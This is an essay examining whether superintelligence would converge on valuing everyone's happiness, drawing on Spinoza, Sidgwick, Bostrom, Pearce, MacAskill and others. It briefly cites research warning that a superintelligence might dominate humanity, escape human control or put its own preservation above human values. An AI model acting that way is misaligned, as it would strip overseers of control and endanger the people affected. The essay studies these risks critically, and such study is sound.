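# Would Very High Intelligence Make the Interests of All Species and Races Converge on Happiness for Everyone?

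## What exactly is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

The convergence claim is that very high intelligence would make the interests of all species and races converge on happiness for everyone. It now comes up mostly in arguments about AI, since those who believe it have less reason to worry about what a superintelligence would want, but it applies equally to enhanced humans or aliens. The idea has roots in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. Anyone who accepts this will expect a mind that knows far more than we do to behave far better.

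### Terms

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In this sense, a burglar can be intelligent even though his goals are bad. Some writers use a broader definition, in which an intelligent being also recognises which goals are worth having. That definition makes the convergence claim almost true by definition, but leaves open whether the machines companies build will be intelligent in that sense.

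The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which he thought were too loosely integrated to be intellects.

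A being's interests are whatever makes its life go better or worse for it, and its welfare is how well that life goes. Happiness is one account of what welfare consists in. On the simplest version, a life goes well to the extent that good feelings outweigh bad ones. On other accounts, getting what one wants also matters, or knowledge and friendship do, regardless of how they feel. The claim that interests converge on happiness therefore takes a side in a dispute about welfare. Interests can also differ from wants, as when a smoker wants a cigarette that is bad for him.

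Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is a being, such as a dog, whose interests matter morally for its own sake.

"Races" covers human groups, such as ethnic groups. In speculation about the future, it also covers extraterrestrials, heavily altered descendants of humans, and digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests of their own. On this wider reading, the superintelligence is itself one of the parties whose interests have to converge.

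### Four things that could converge

Two minds converge in their beliefs when they agree about what is good. They converge in their final goals when they want the same things for their own sake. Their behaviour converges when they act in ways that fit together, for whatever reason, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. Their interests converge only when what makes life better for one also makes it better for the other.

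Suppose that two patients will each die without a certain drug, and the hospital has only one dose. Both believe it should go to whoever would live longer with it, and both accept the doctors' opinion about who that is. They agree on the principle and the facts. They may also share a final goal, and the patient who loses may even tell the nurse to give the drug to the other. She still dies, which is against her interests. Greater intelligence would help her only if it enabled one of them to find a way to produce a second dose.

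A superintelligence might find a way to remove conflicts of interest, and many hopeful predictions are of this sort. Altman (2025), who runs the AI company OpenAI, expects in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and adds that with these "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. The condition about governance matters a great deal, because abundance determines how much there is to share but not who gets a share. The commentator Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, lists things a threatened superintelligence could do short of exterminating people. It could arrange matters so that its interests and ours no longer meaningfully conflict, or it could leave Earth for the rest of the Solar System. Conflict would then end even if the machine didn't care about anyone's happiness, which falls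 well short of the convergence claim.

### The moral route

The usual argument for the claim runs through morality and needs five steps.

1. Intelligence brings moral understanding. A mind that becomes much better at achieving goals also becomes much better at seeing what is good and right, supposing that there is something there to see.
2. That understanding favours happiness. The mind concludes that happiness is what matters, and not (say) obedience to God, beauty or the survival of ecosystems.
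3. The understanding covers every being. The mind arrives at impartial concern, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Pigs and foreigners count along with the mind's makers.
4. The understanding motivates. The mind acts on what it has understood, even against the goals it started with.
5. The interests can all be met together. Some possible arrangement of the world makes everybody happy at once, including animals that now live by eating one another.

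The argument works only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. At 95% per step, the chance is still only about 77%. These numbers are illustrative, but this is why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The most discussed gap is between understanding and motivation. Bostrom granted that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit" a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking. But he held that its designers would have to specify its original motives, and that its one supreme goal could be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible. This view became the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosopher David Pearce argues instead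 that a mind that fully understood what others feel would thereby care about them.

The convergence claim holds that high intelligence would itself produce the motive to care about every sentient being. This is a stronger claim than that designers might supply the motive. If they succeeded, the result could be just as good, but their choice would explain it, and a different choice would have produced an equally intelligent machine with different motives.

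### The self-interested route

A second argument doesn't depend on morality. Rivals who care only about themselves can still see that they would do better by making a deal than by fighting. They often fail to make one because they are in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. Arms races are the standard example. On this argument, very intelligent parties might escape dilemmas that humans can't, because they could foresee more and negotiate faster.

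*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, an essay on an internet forum, makes a version of this claim, which it calls "enlightened self-interest". A superintelligence that planned far enough ahead might preserve other forms of life as insurance, since a diverse world survives more kinds of shock. It might also come to regard all life as part of its own continued existence. The essay concedes that an AI that shares power may lose out to one that seizes it, and it offers its arguments as intuition pumps, not proofs.

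This route requires less of a mind than the moral one but also achieves less. Initially, only the parties' behaviour converges. They keep their separate final goals and cooperate for as long as they benefit. The route also includes only those who have something to bargain with. Two superpowers can threaten and reward each other, but a battery hen can do neither, so her happiness counts in the agreement only if one of the negotiators already cares about her or happens to benefit from it.

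### Who says this now

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of the research lab Google X, has made a version of this claim to large podcast audiences. In *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), an episode of The Diary of a CEO, he predicted 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with a clear slide starting in 2027. He blamed the dystopia on people who use AI for war, control and profit. He expects it to ease when competition forces leaders to hand all their decisions to machines, which he called "our salvation". He predicted that energy and manufacturing would then cost almost nothing, in a world where "literally every human has anything they ask for".

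Gawdat's argument for trusting the machines takes at least its vocabulary from physics. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder, that the role of intelligence is to restore order, and that more intelligent beings waste less in doing so. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, so he concludes that a superintelligence will not want to do it. He adds that the smartest people want every species on Earth to survive, as long as ego does not rule them.

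The weak point is the word "waste", because what counts as waste depends on the goal. A machine that wanted only paperclips would also avoid waste, and it would consider a forest a wasteful use of land. Steven Bartlett, the interviewer, raised this problem by asking whether an efficient AI would want people to burden the health service, or want him to have children. Gawdat replied that life creates abundance through more life. It does not kill the tigers but produces more deer, and the tigers eat the weakest of them. This is a reasonable account of how species persist, but not of happiness for everyone, because the deer that get eaten have interests too.

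He has also said things about intelligence that seem to conflict. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, another podcast interview, he said that "intelligence is not inherently good or inherently bad" and that people could use it for total abundance or for total destruction. Later in the same conversation he called superior intelligence altruistic by definition (the transcript has "all touristic", evidently a mishearing). He reconciles the two statements with a curve. More intelligence at first improves a person's effect on the world. The effect turns negative when people are clever enough to run a country or a corporation but not clever enough to talk to their enemies, and it becomes good again at higher levels of intelligence. He says an AI commander ordered to kill a million people would find the order stupid, since it could settle matters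 with the opposing AI in a microsecond. That example is the self-interested route, and his other support for the upward end of the curve is the argument about waste.

Gawdat acknowledged to Digital Disruption that "inevitable" expresses his own conviction and that nobody knows the future. He is also building an AI service about love and relationships, partly so that the machines that later take charge will understand what humans want. The precaution is sensible, but it would seem unnecessary if intelligence alone were enough to make interests converge.

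Some people on internet forums defend a bolder version, in which intelligence and evaluation cannot be separated. They argue that the same pattern recognition that identifies an elegant proof also identifies what is valuable, so a machine able to improve itself could not keep a destructive goal, and attempts to control it merely delay the good outcome. But a mind can recognize that something is elegant without thinking it worth protecting; for example, it can know exactly why hexagonal cells save wax without caring about bees.

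The AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa makes a more careful case in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024). He starts from the danger that a superintelligence could dominate the world and reduce humanity to a subordinate role. He thinks human welfare would probably survive this if the superintelligence had a universal altruism that valued all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it. He accepts that, given the orthogonality thesis, such altruism may not be there from the start. But he thinks it might develop through the superintelligence's need to secure its own survival within a society, which belongs to the self-interested route, or through its own exploration of values, which belongs to the moral route. He calls the outcome "a realistic and promising prospect".

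Yamakawa's other work suggests that he uses "prospect" literally, to mean something that may happen. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi propose "superintelligent ethics induction", which is meant to make altruism more likely in a machine that has left human control. In a further paper, Yamakawa expects societies of digital life forms to be harmonious and to support human society, on the condition that someone has designed them properly. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, warn that a superintelligence may put its own preservation above human values, with catastrophic risks. None of this amounts to a claim that intelligence alone would make interests converge on happiness for everyone.

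### Do people take it for granted?

Few people will have met these arguments, but many already seem to hold part of the conclusion. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies with about 3,900 participants from the United Kingdom. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Experts had supposedly rated Tom or the machine extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. People expected both Tom and the machine to be more moral when they read that intelligence was high. In another study, 739 people first read about a human or an AI that was low in intelligence or morality, and then about a breakthrough that drastically raised that trait. When intelligence rose, people also gave higher ratings of morality, and the increase was larger for the AI.

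Calling a machine "moral" might mean only that it knows the rules, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, justifying actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). This is close to the distinction between the first and fourth steps of the moral route. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards, which should have discouraged participants from inferring anything about motives.

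Among 353 people who read about an agent of high or low intelligence, the intelligent agent was rated higher on competence and, by a smaller margin, on motivation. Another 362 people gave ratings before and after a breakthrough in intelligence. Their ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. In the last study, 365 people stated directly how much the jump in intelligence would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to increase by about as much for the AI as for the human.

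In that last study, the same people expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though across the nine studies the results on danger went in both directions. So the belief that Myers and Everett found is weaker than the convergence claim. People thought a more intelligent machine would care more, but it might still need watching.

The studies are limited because participants judged short descriptions rather than real systems, and people in other countries may think differently. Myers and Everett also cite earlier, contrary work in which people associated superhuman mental ability in technologically enhanced humans with immorality. Some participants may have assumed that well-meaning developers would look after the machine's ethics, although the descriptions named a breakthrough in intelligence as the only change. That assumption has some merit for today's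 products. More capable models do tend to match human moral intuitions better, and Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who mistakenly credits intelligence instead will still judge those products correctly, but will misjudge a capable model that nobody has trained this way.

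## Would reasoning lead every mind to value everyone's happiness?

Two mathematicians who start from the same axioms and make no mistakes will accept the same theorems, whatever they hoped to prove. If ethics is like mathematics, minds that reason well enough should agree about what is good, whether they are humans, aliens or machines. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick both tried to work out ethics this way. Spinoza thought he had succeeded, at least for human beings. Sidgwick got closer to showing that reason supports happiness for everyone, but found he could not refute the case for selfishness.

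### Spinoza: reasonable people want the same good

In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza set out his philosophy like a geometry textbook, proving each proposition from earlier ones. His ethics starts from self-interest. He argues that everyone tries to preserve himself, and that a rational person seeks whatever is really useful to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* classes this as ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue his own good. Spinoza was writing for readers who thought this principle leads to wickedness, and he wanted to prove that it leads to virtue. His proof is in Part IV, mostly in propositions 35 to 37.

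1. Whatever agrees with our nature is good for us. Things harm us only through what is contrary to our nature.
2. Passions such as envy depend on outside causes, and they make people differ from one another and fight. Reasoning comes from human nature alone.
3. What people judge to be good by reason really is good for human nature, and so for every human being. People who live by reason therefore always agree in nature (proposition 35).
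4. What reasonable people want most is to understand, and above all to know God, whom Spinoza more or less equated with nature as a whole. Everyone can have this good equally (proposition 36).
5. Nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason. A reasonable person will therefore try to make others reasonable too, which means wanting them to have the understanding that he wants for himself (proposition 37).

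Spinoza's argument depends heavily on the claim that everyone can share the highest good. He considers two men, Peter and Paul, who love the same thing when only Peter has it, and Paul hates Peter for this. Spinoza says they quarrel because Peter thinks of the thing as his and Paul thinks of it as lost, not because they both love it. Even if he is right, Paul still doesn't have the thing. The argument avoids such cases only because Spinoza thinks reasonable people want understanding above all, and Peter's understanding leaves no less for Paul. Anyone who thinks happiness also requires food, medicine or somewhere to live will expect reasonable people's interests to conflict sometimes.

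Spinoza's reasonable person also wants others to do well because they are useful to him. Spinoza writes that two individuals of the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone. This was a fair description of life in seventeenth-century Holland, but a superintelligence might gain little from human help, and it could copy itself if it wanted a partner of its own nature.

The argument also applies only to humans, as Spinoza makes clear in his first note to proposition 37. He holds that we may use animals "as we please" because their nature and emotions differ from ours, though he does not deny that they feel. He blames the law against slaughtering animals on "vain superstition and womanish pity". He adds that a being's rights extend as far as its power, so humans have far greater rights over animals than animals have over humans. If a superintelligence has a nature unlike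 ours and much more power, then by the same reasoning it could use people as it pleased. So even if Spinoza's proof works, it produces agreement only among reasonable beings of one kind, and gives them no reason to care about any other kind.

### Sidgwick's self-evident principles

Sidgwick did not want concern for others to depend on whether they are useful. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he looked for moral principles as evident as the axioms of arithmetic. He found three, but most familiar rules failed this test. For example, he thought "I ought to speak the truth" may well be correct but needs further justification.

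Under Sidgwick's principle of justice, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. Their natures or circumstances must differ in a way that gives a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Sidgwick admitted that this does little more than put the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception. A superintelligence could cite its greater intelligence as a ground, and we could not tell from the principle alone whether that ground was reasonable.

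The principle of prudence is that a later time in one's life does not matter more or less than the present just because it is later. A person may discount a future pleasure because it is uncertain, but not merely because he has to wait for it.

Sidgwick reached the principle of benevolence by applying the same reasoning to people instead of times. Just as a person's good over a lifetime combines the good of many moments, the universal good combines the good of many individuals. He found it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. He deduced that each of us is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except when the other person's good is smaller, or when he knows less about it or can do less to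 bring it about. In practice, he thought, these exceptions mean that most people should mainly look after those close to them.

Prudence and benevolence would apply equally well if the good consisted of knowledge or beauty, so Sidgwick argued separately that happiness is the ultimate good. He thought people resist this idea partly because they imagine each individual pursuing his own happiness, which is a narrow and brief thing to live for. Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with equal amounts of each cancelling out. Spinoza had left animals out, but Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to exclude the pleasure of any sentient being.

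The result is classical utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximize total happiness. If every step of the argument were as certain as arithmetic, a sufficiently intelligent mind would almost certainly see that everyone's happiness matters.

### Why reason also supports self-interest

But moments differ from people, because someone who saves for retirement will enjoy the money himself later, whereas nobody lives everyone's life. Sidgwick recognized this difficulty, writing that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that a person is therefore concerned with his own existence in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's.

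This gives the egoist a way to avoid the argument. If he claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that other people's happiness is good too. But he can instead claim only that the rational thing for him to pursue is his own happiness, and Sidgwick did not see how to prove him wrong.

Sidgwick thought that someone can find benevolence self-evident and still hold that it is irrational to sacrifice his own happiness for anything else. He held both views himself. Suppose a soldier can save five comrades by falling on a grenade, and all six men have equally good lives ahead of them. Benevolence requires him to fall on it, but prudence requires him to run. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

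Duty and self-interest would not conflict if doing right always benefited the person who did it. Sidgwick granted that in any tolerable society it usually does. But the more closely he examined the rewards and punishments that come from law, public opinion and conscience, the harder he found it to believe that they are always enough. A God who rewarded the good would guarantee the benefit. Sidgwick wanted this to be true, but he found no self-evident principle that showed it was, and he observed that a large proportion of human desires go unfulfilled. Without such a guarantee, practical reason is "divided against itself" whenever duty and self-interest clearly conflict, and what a person does depends on which of their non-rational impulses are stronger.

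If Sidgwick was right, more intelligence would not lead every mind to value everyone's happiness, because the soldier who runs has made no mistake that a cleverer soldier would correct. One superintelligence could devote itself to everyone's happiness and another to its own without either reasoning badly. The difference would come from the motives their makers or their history had given them.

Sidgwick saw a practical remedy in improving laws, social approval and moral training until it became prudent for every individual to promote the general good. Duty and self-interest would then conflict less often, but this would not show that it is more rational to follow one than the other.

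### Can evolution break the tie?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that reason favours impartiality. They borrowed their method from the philosopher Sharon Street, who had used it against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Street argued that natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. It removes a reason for trusting a belief without showing that the belief is false, much as finding a magnet beside a compass removes the reason for trusting the needle.

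De Lazari-Radek and Singer applied the method to both sides of Sidgwick's conflict. Natural selection easily explains why people put themselves and their relatives first. It does not so easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since anyone who acted on that belief would have given time and food to other people's children. They explain the belief as a by-product of reason, in a passage that Bramble (2017) quotes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. The ability to reason helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and beings that have it may also discover truths that don't help them survive. The method therefore removes the support for self-interest but not for benevolence.

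This would be encouraging for the convergence claim. A machine has not inherited selfishness from evolution as we have, so it might see the case for impartiality more clearly than we do. But its training must not have given it a similar bias, since training can also instil values for reasons unrelated to their truth.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts that this argument applies to egoism. Natural selection may explain why people give priority to themselves and their families. But Sidgwick's egoist thinks he has reason to promote *only* his own good, which is a much stranger view. In the small communities where our ancestors lived, plain selfishness was probably a poor way to leave descendants. Natural selection may therefore better explain why most people reject egoism than why some accept it.

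Kahane's main objection would apply even if the target were right. Benevolence tells us to count everyone's good equally, but not what that good is. To conclude that it is happiness, we need to believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection. As Street pointed out, a creature that relished breaking its bones would not have left many descendants. So if evolutionary origins discredit our partiality towards ourselves, they should also discredit our belief that pain is bad. The accounts of a good life most likely to survive this argument are those that never helped anyone reproduce. Kahane's examples include celibate spiritual communion with God.

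Kahane considers several ways out. One is to say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but people who favour their own families say that reason confirms their view too. Another is to insist that we may rely on our firmest convictions when we judge where our beliefs came from, but many people's firmest convictions concern their own children. Giving up moral realism would stop the origins of our values from counting against them, but moral truth would then depend on human attitudes, most of which are far from impartial. The moral route to convergence needs both impartiality and the badness of pain, and Kahane concludes that the evolutionary argument lets its supporters keep only one.

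Bramble replies that our belief in the badness of pain is among the hardest to debunk. A creature that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid injury, so it gains little by also believing that pain is bad. The usual explanation for why creatures hate pain is that injuries hurt, and natural selection favoured animals that hated the feeling. Bramble suggests instead that animals may have hated pain from the start, because it really is bad and even a simple creature can tell, and that selection then favoured those for which injury happened to be painful.

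He admits a third possibility, that pain and the hatred of it evolved together as an efficient general alarm. This would debunk the belief, but he finds it implausible, because any feeling could then have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. His argument is not very convincing, because an alarm that animals could calmly ignore would work poorly, so selection might well have produced one that seems to deserve hatred.

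If Bramble is right, every creature that feels pain has the same evidence that pain is bad, which would be important support for convergence. But it would not refute the egoist, who agrees that pain is bad for whoever feels it but asks why he should care about anyone else's.

In the most recent contribution, an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism once one examines its assumptions about evolution and personal identity. The egoist relies on a deep difference between his own future and everyone else's. If only memories and habits connect a person to his future self, that difference looks shallower. For a digital mind that can copy itself, it may even be unclear whose good counts as its own. But Crisp also considers how much competent philosophers disagree, and argues for a more sceptical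 position.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

Philosophers may disagree because they are not intelligent enough. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether people would agree if they had superintelligent help. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. These people would have to want to do good, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who helps the poor, but would carry on unchanged if she learned that something else did more good, does not have this motive. A surprising number of people who commented on drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and then pursuing it, which comes close to the convergence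 claim.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future would achieve most of the value it could, which is a demanding standard. A world where everyone was moderately happy might fall far short of it. Some of their arguments therefore give more reason to doubt agreement on the best possible future than to doubt agreement that everyone should have a decent life.

People with very different outlooks already value many of the same things, such as health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could lead them to agree.

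But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people value for its own sake. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both would recommend medicine today. With much better technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, and the second might think people's lives were getting worse as they approached it.

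People also have reasons to conform. Those with unusual moral views can lose friends and trading partners, and powerful groups can pressure weaker ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, "conveniently experienced divine revelation" that it should prohibit plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would have less reason to conform.

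Most people have also done very little moral reflection so far. If they started with similar values, their views cannot have moved far apart yet, but they may after much more reflection. Advanced technology would add more ways for their views to diverge, because people could alter their own natures and take advice from AI systems with different training.

The comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly like wandering. If the walkers were all climbing the same mountain, they would get closer together as they neared the summit. So whether more reflection would bring minds together depends on whether there is anything in ethics that reflection would lead them all towards.

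### Does moral progress point to one destination?

History offers some evidence that values converge. Over the last few hundred years, prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women have improved. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, has found that values tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as societies industrialise and then develop knowledge-based economies. Even most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better educated, even wiser minds might go further in the same direction.

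Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this weak evidence. We grew up with modern values, so history would naturally seem to us to have moved in the right direction. The trend may also have causes that have little to do with wisdom. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may have spread because societies that hold them do better economically, an advantage that might disappear once human labour has no economic value.

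The record is also more mixed than it looks. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness might regret that families have become smaller. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. The same person would count mass imprisonment and factory farming as large steps backwards.

How the progress came about also matters. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing on their own behalf. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do this, and engineers might even design digital minds that never complained about their servitude. If progress depends on victims speaking up for themselves, it will not reach every sentient being, however long it continues. But many of the British campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain from abolition, and cases like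 theirs are probably the best historical evidence that moral arguments can widen people's concern.

### What better reasoning could settle

Machines might also be much better at ethics than we are. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's comparison of our most celebrated philosophers to dogs barely managing to walk on their hind legs. They think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. Each person might then run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. This should settle factual disputes and correct errors that people would recognise as soon as someone pointed them out. If most moral disagreement comes from such disputes and errors, most of it should disappear.

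Reasoning would leave disagreements between people who have their facts right and do not contradict themselves. A man who cares only about his own nation can be consistent, and he need not change his mind however much he learns about foreigners. He might not want to find out whether he is mistaken. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that many people would use AI advisers in the same way.

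They also imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests before a stranger's. Most people in his position would probably still buy the present. If an adviser tried to explain the argument that would eventually persuade him, he might understand it no better than a Sumerian priest would understand why online privacy matters.

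These examples concern humans who receive advice. A defender of the convergence claim can reply that a superintelligence would follow the argument itself, without needing anyone to simplify it. That is a fair reply to the example of the priest, but the example of the person buying the present is harder to answer, because he already expects the argument to succeed and still prefers what he wants now.

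There is little sign so far that great wealth makes people more generous, though it might, since those who have everything they want for themselves can help others at little cost. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or around 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no limit, since someone might always want more galaxies than his rival has.

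### A dilemma about moral truth

The main argument that Moorhouse and MacAskill give is meant to work whether or not moral realism is true.

If there is a correct moral view, superintelligent advisers might well find it. But it need not resemble anything people already want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it would strike most people as weird or even alien. People who learned it might not be motivated to act on it. Moral internalism holds that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If that is true, people might prefer not to learn the correct view, just as they sometimes avoid being told how much they ought to give to charity.

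This half of the dilemma depends on guesses about what the moral truth contains and how humans would react to it. The truth might be no stranger than the idea that suffering is bad whoever suffers, which most people can already understand. A superintelligence without human attachments might not find the truth alien at all, although it might have to give up goals of its own to follow that truth.

If moral realism is false, no moral view is correct independently of our attitudes. On the simplest version of anti-realism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People's preferences differ, not least because most people care far more about whether they themselves starve than about whether people in general do. On a more sophisticated version, one outcome is better if an idealised version of you would prefer it, after correcting your factual errors and thinking for a long time. But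 people can idealise themselves in different ways. One person might trust his first intuitions while another gives them up for a simpler theory, and they may differ in how far they are willing to move from their present values. Someone who doubts that ethics has objective standards has little reason to accept that there is a single correct way to idealise.

This second half of the dilemma is more persuasive. Correcting mistakes makes people's beliefs more accurate and their values more consistent, but many different sets of values are compatible with the same facts. Humans might still end up with fairly similar values because they start with fairly similar ones, but a machine or an alien might start with very different values from ours.

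### Two utilitarians who still disagree

Even people who agreed on Sidgwick's conclusion would still have much to settle. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism after reflection. To agree on the best future, they would also have to agree on what pleasure is, and on which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. If both believe the right kind of computation is enough for a mind to have experiences, they still have to decide which experiences are best, including some that no being has ever had. If realism is false, nothing about the experiences themselves determines which are best.

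One of them might want to fill a galaxy with simple minds in steady bliss, while the other might want to fill it with fewer minds that feel something like the enjoyment of great music. Each could think the other's galaxy was mostly wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare their chance of agreeing to the chance that two people would pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

People who are unsure about utilitarianism have more choices to make. They have to decide whether welfare consists of pleasure or something else, whether anything besides welfare matters, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. If extra amounts of some good matter less and less, they also need an exact formula for how quickly its value declines.

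How much this damages the convergence claim depends on how much happiness the claim predicts. The two utilitarians would both cure painful diseases, and neither would torture anyone for fun. They could make the same improvements for a long time. Their disagreement would start to matter when the easy improvements ran out and they had to decide what to do with the remaining resources. By then, their shared theory might not protect the people who already existed, because a utilitarian who could produce more happiness by using those people's resources for other minds would have a reason to do so.

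### How likely is broad convergence?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly converge at all, even under good conditions. In the second, humans converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally do not converge with them. In the third, a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. Many people hold the second view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think their own arguments make it less plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same place. They consider the first and third possibilities more likely.

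They recommend acting much more on the assumption that broad convergence is possible, mainly because the future would then contain far more value and efforts to improve it would achieve more. This is a reason to prepare for convergence, but it doesn't make convergence more likely. They consider widespread convergence unlikely overall, and place more hope in a minority who care about the good and can trade with everyone else. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5–10%.

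Very different beings would converge only if something about the world itself led them to the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two examples. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other. Or the value of an experience might be present in the experience itself, so that having a good experience inclines any being to believe that the experience is good.

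## Would fully understanding other beings' feelings make a mind care about them?

The philosopher David Pearce thinks an egoist who ignores other people's pain is missing information. If the egoist fully understood what other beings feel, he would feel it too, and he could no more ignore their pain than leave his own hand in a fire. If Pearce is right, fully understanding others' feelings includes being motivated to act on them.

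### Pearce's argument

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) acknowledges that a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence seems coherent, and that some sociopaths who do well on IQ tests know that their victims suffer. He argues that these sociopaths know it only in a thin sense.

1. Experiences are part of the world. Someone's agony is as objective a feature of nature as the mass of an electron, so a mind that cannot grasp it is ignorant of something, however much physics it knows.
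2. A mind can represent a thing more or less adequately. Someone who knows how nerves carry signals, and can predict when a patient will scream, has captured the formal side of pain but not what it is like.
3. To represent what pain is like, a mind has to feel it.
4. Whoever feels agony knows that it matters. Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense. Anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter has therefore not represented it adequately.
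5. This knowledge moves a mind to act. People pull their hands out of fires without first working out how an "ought" can follow from an "is". Pearce suggests that a mind that felt everyone's pain would do something similar for every suffering being it could reach.

On this view, callousness is an intellectual failure. Pearce thinks nearly all of us are callous because natural selection favoured animals that treated themselves as the centre of the world. He suggests we may all be "ignorant quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a better mind.

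Pearce supports the third step with a fable about a tribe of excellent reasoners who have been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he becomes convinced these experiences are important. He is right, but he can't persuade the others, and better logic would not help them. Pearce thinks we are in much the same position when it comes to what other creatures feel.

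Pearce also recognizes that wanting happiness for oneself does not automatically lead to wanting it for everyone. Genghis Khan presumably wanted to be happy, but he "wasn't trying to spread universal bliss". Pearce's argument depends on a mind that takes up every point of view impartially, which he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence. Besides the mathematical and rule-following ability that IQ tests measure, it would need a unified picture of its surroundings, a self, and the ability to take other perspectives, tell what is important from what is trivial, and explore unfamiliar kinds of consciousness. This sense of intelligence includes much more than the ability to achieve goals.

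### What Pearce concedes

Pearce does not claim that every powerful system would be kind. He says a machine without feelings "can't know or care", and could do great good or great harm depending on its program. He also expects that ordinary digital computers will never be conscious in any significant way, because he suspects that unified experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. He admits this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such effects would vanish within about a ten-trillionth of a second, which most scientists consider too short for a brain to use.

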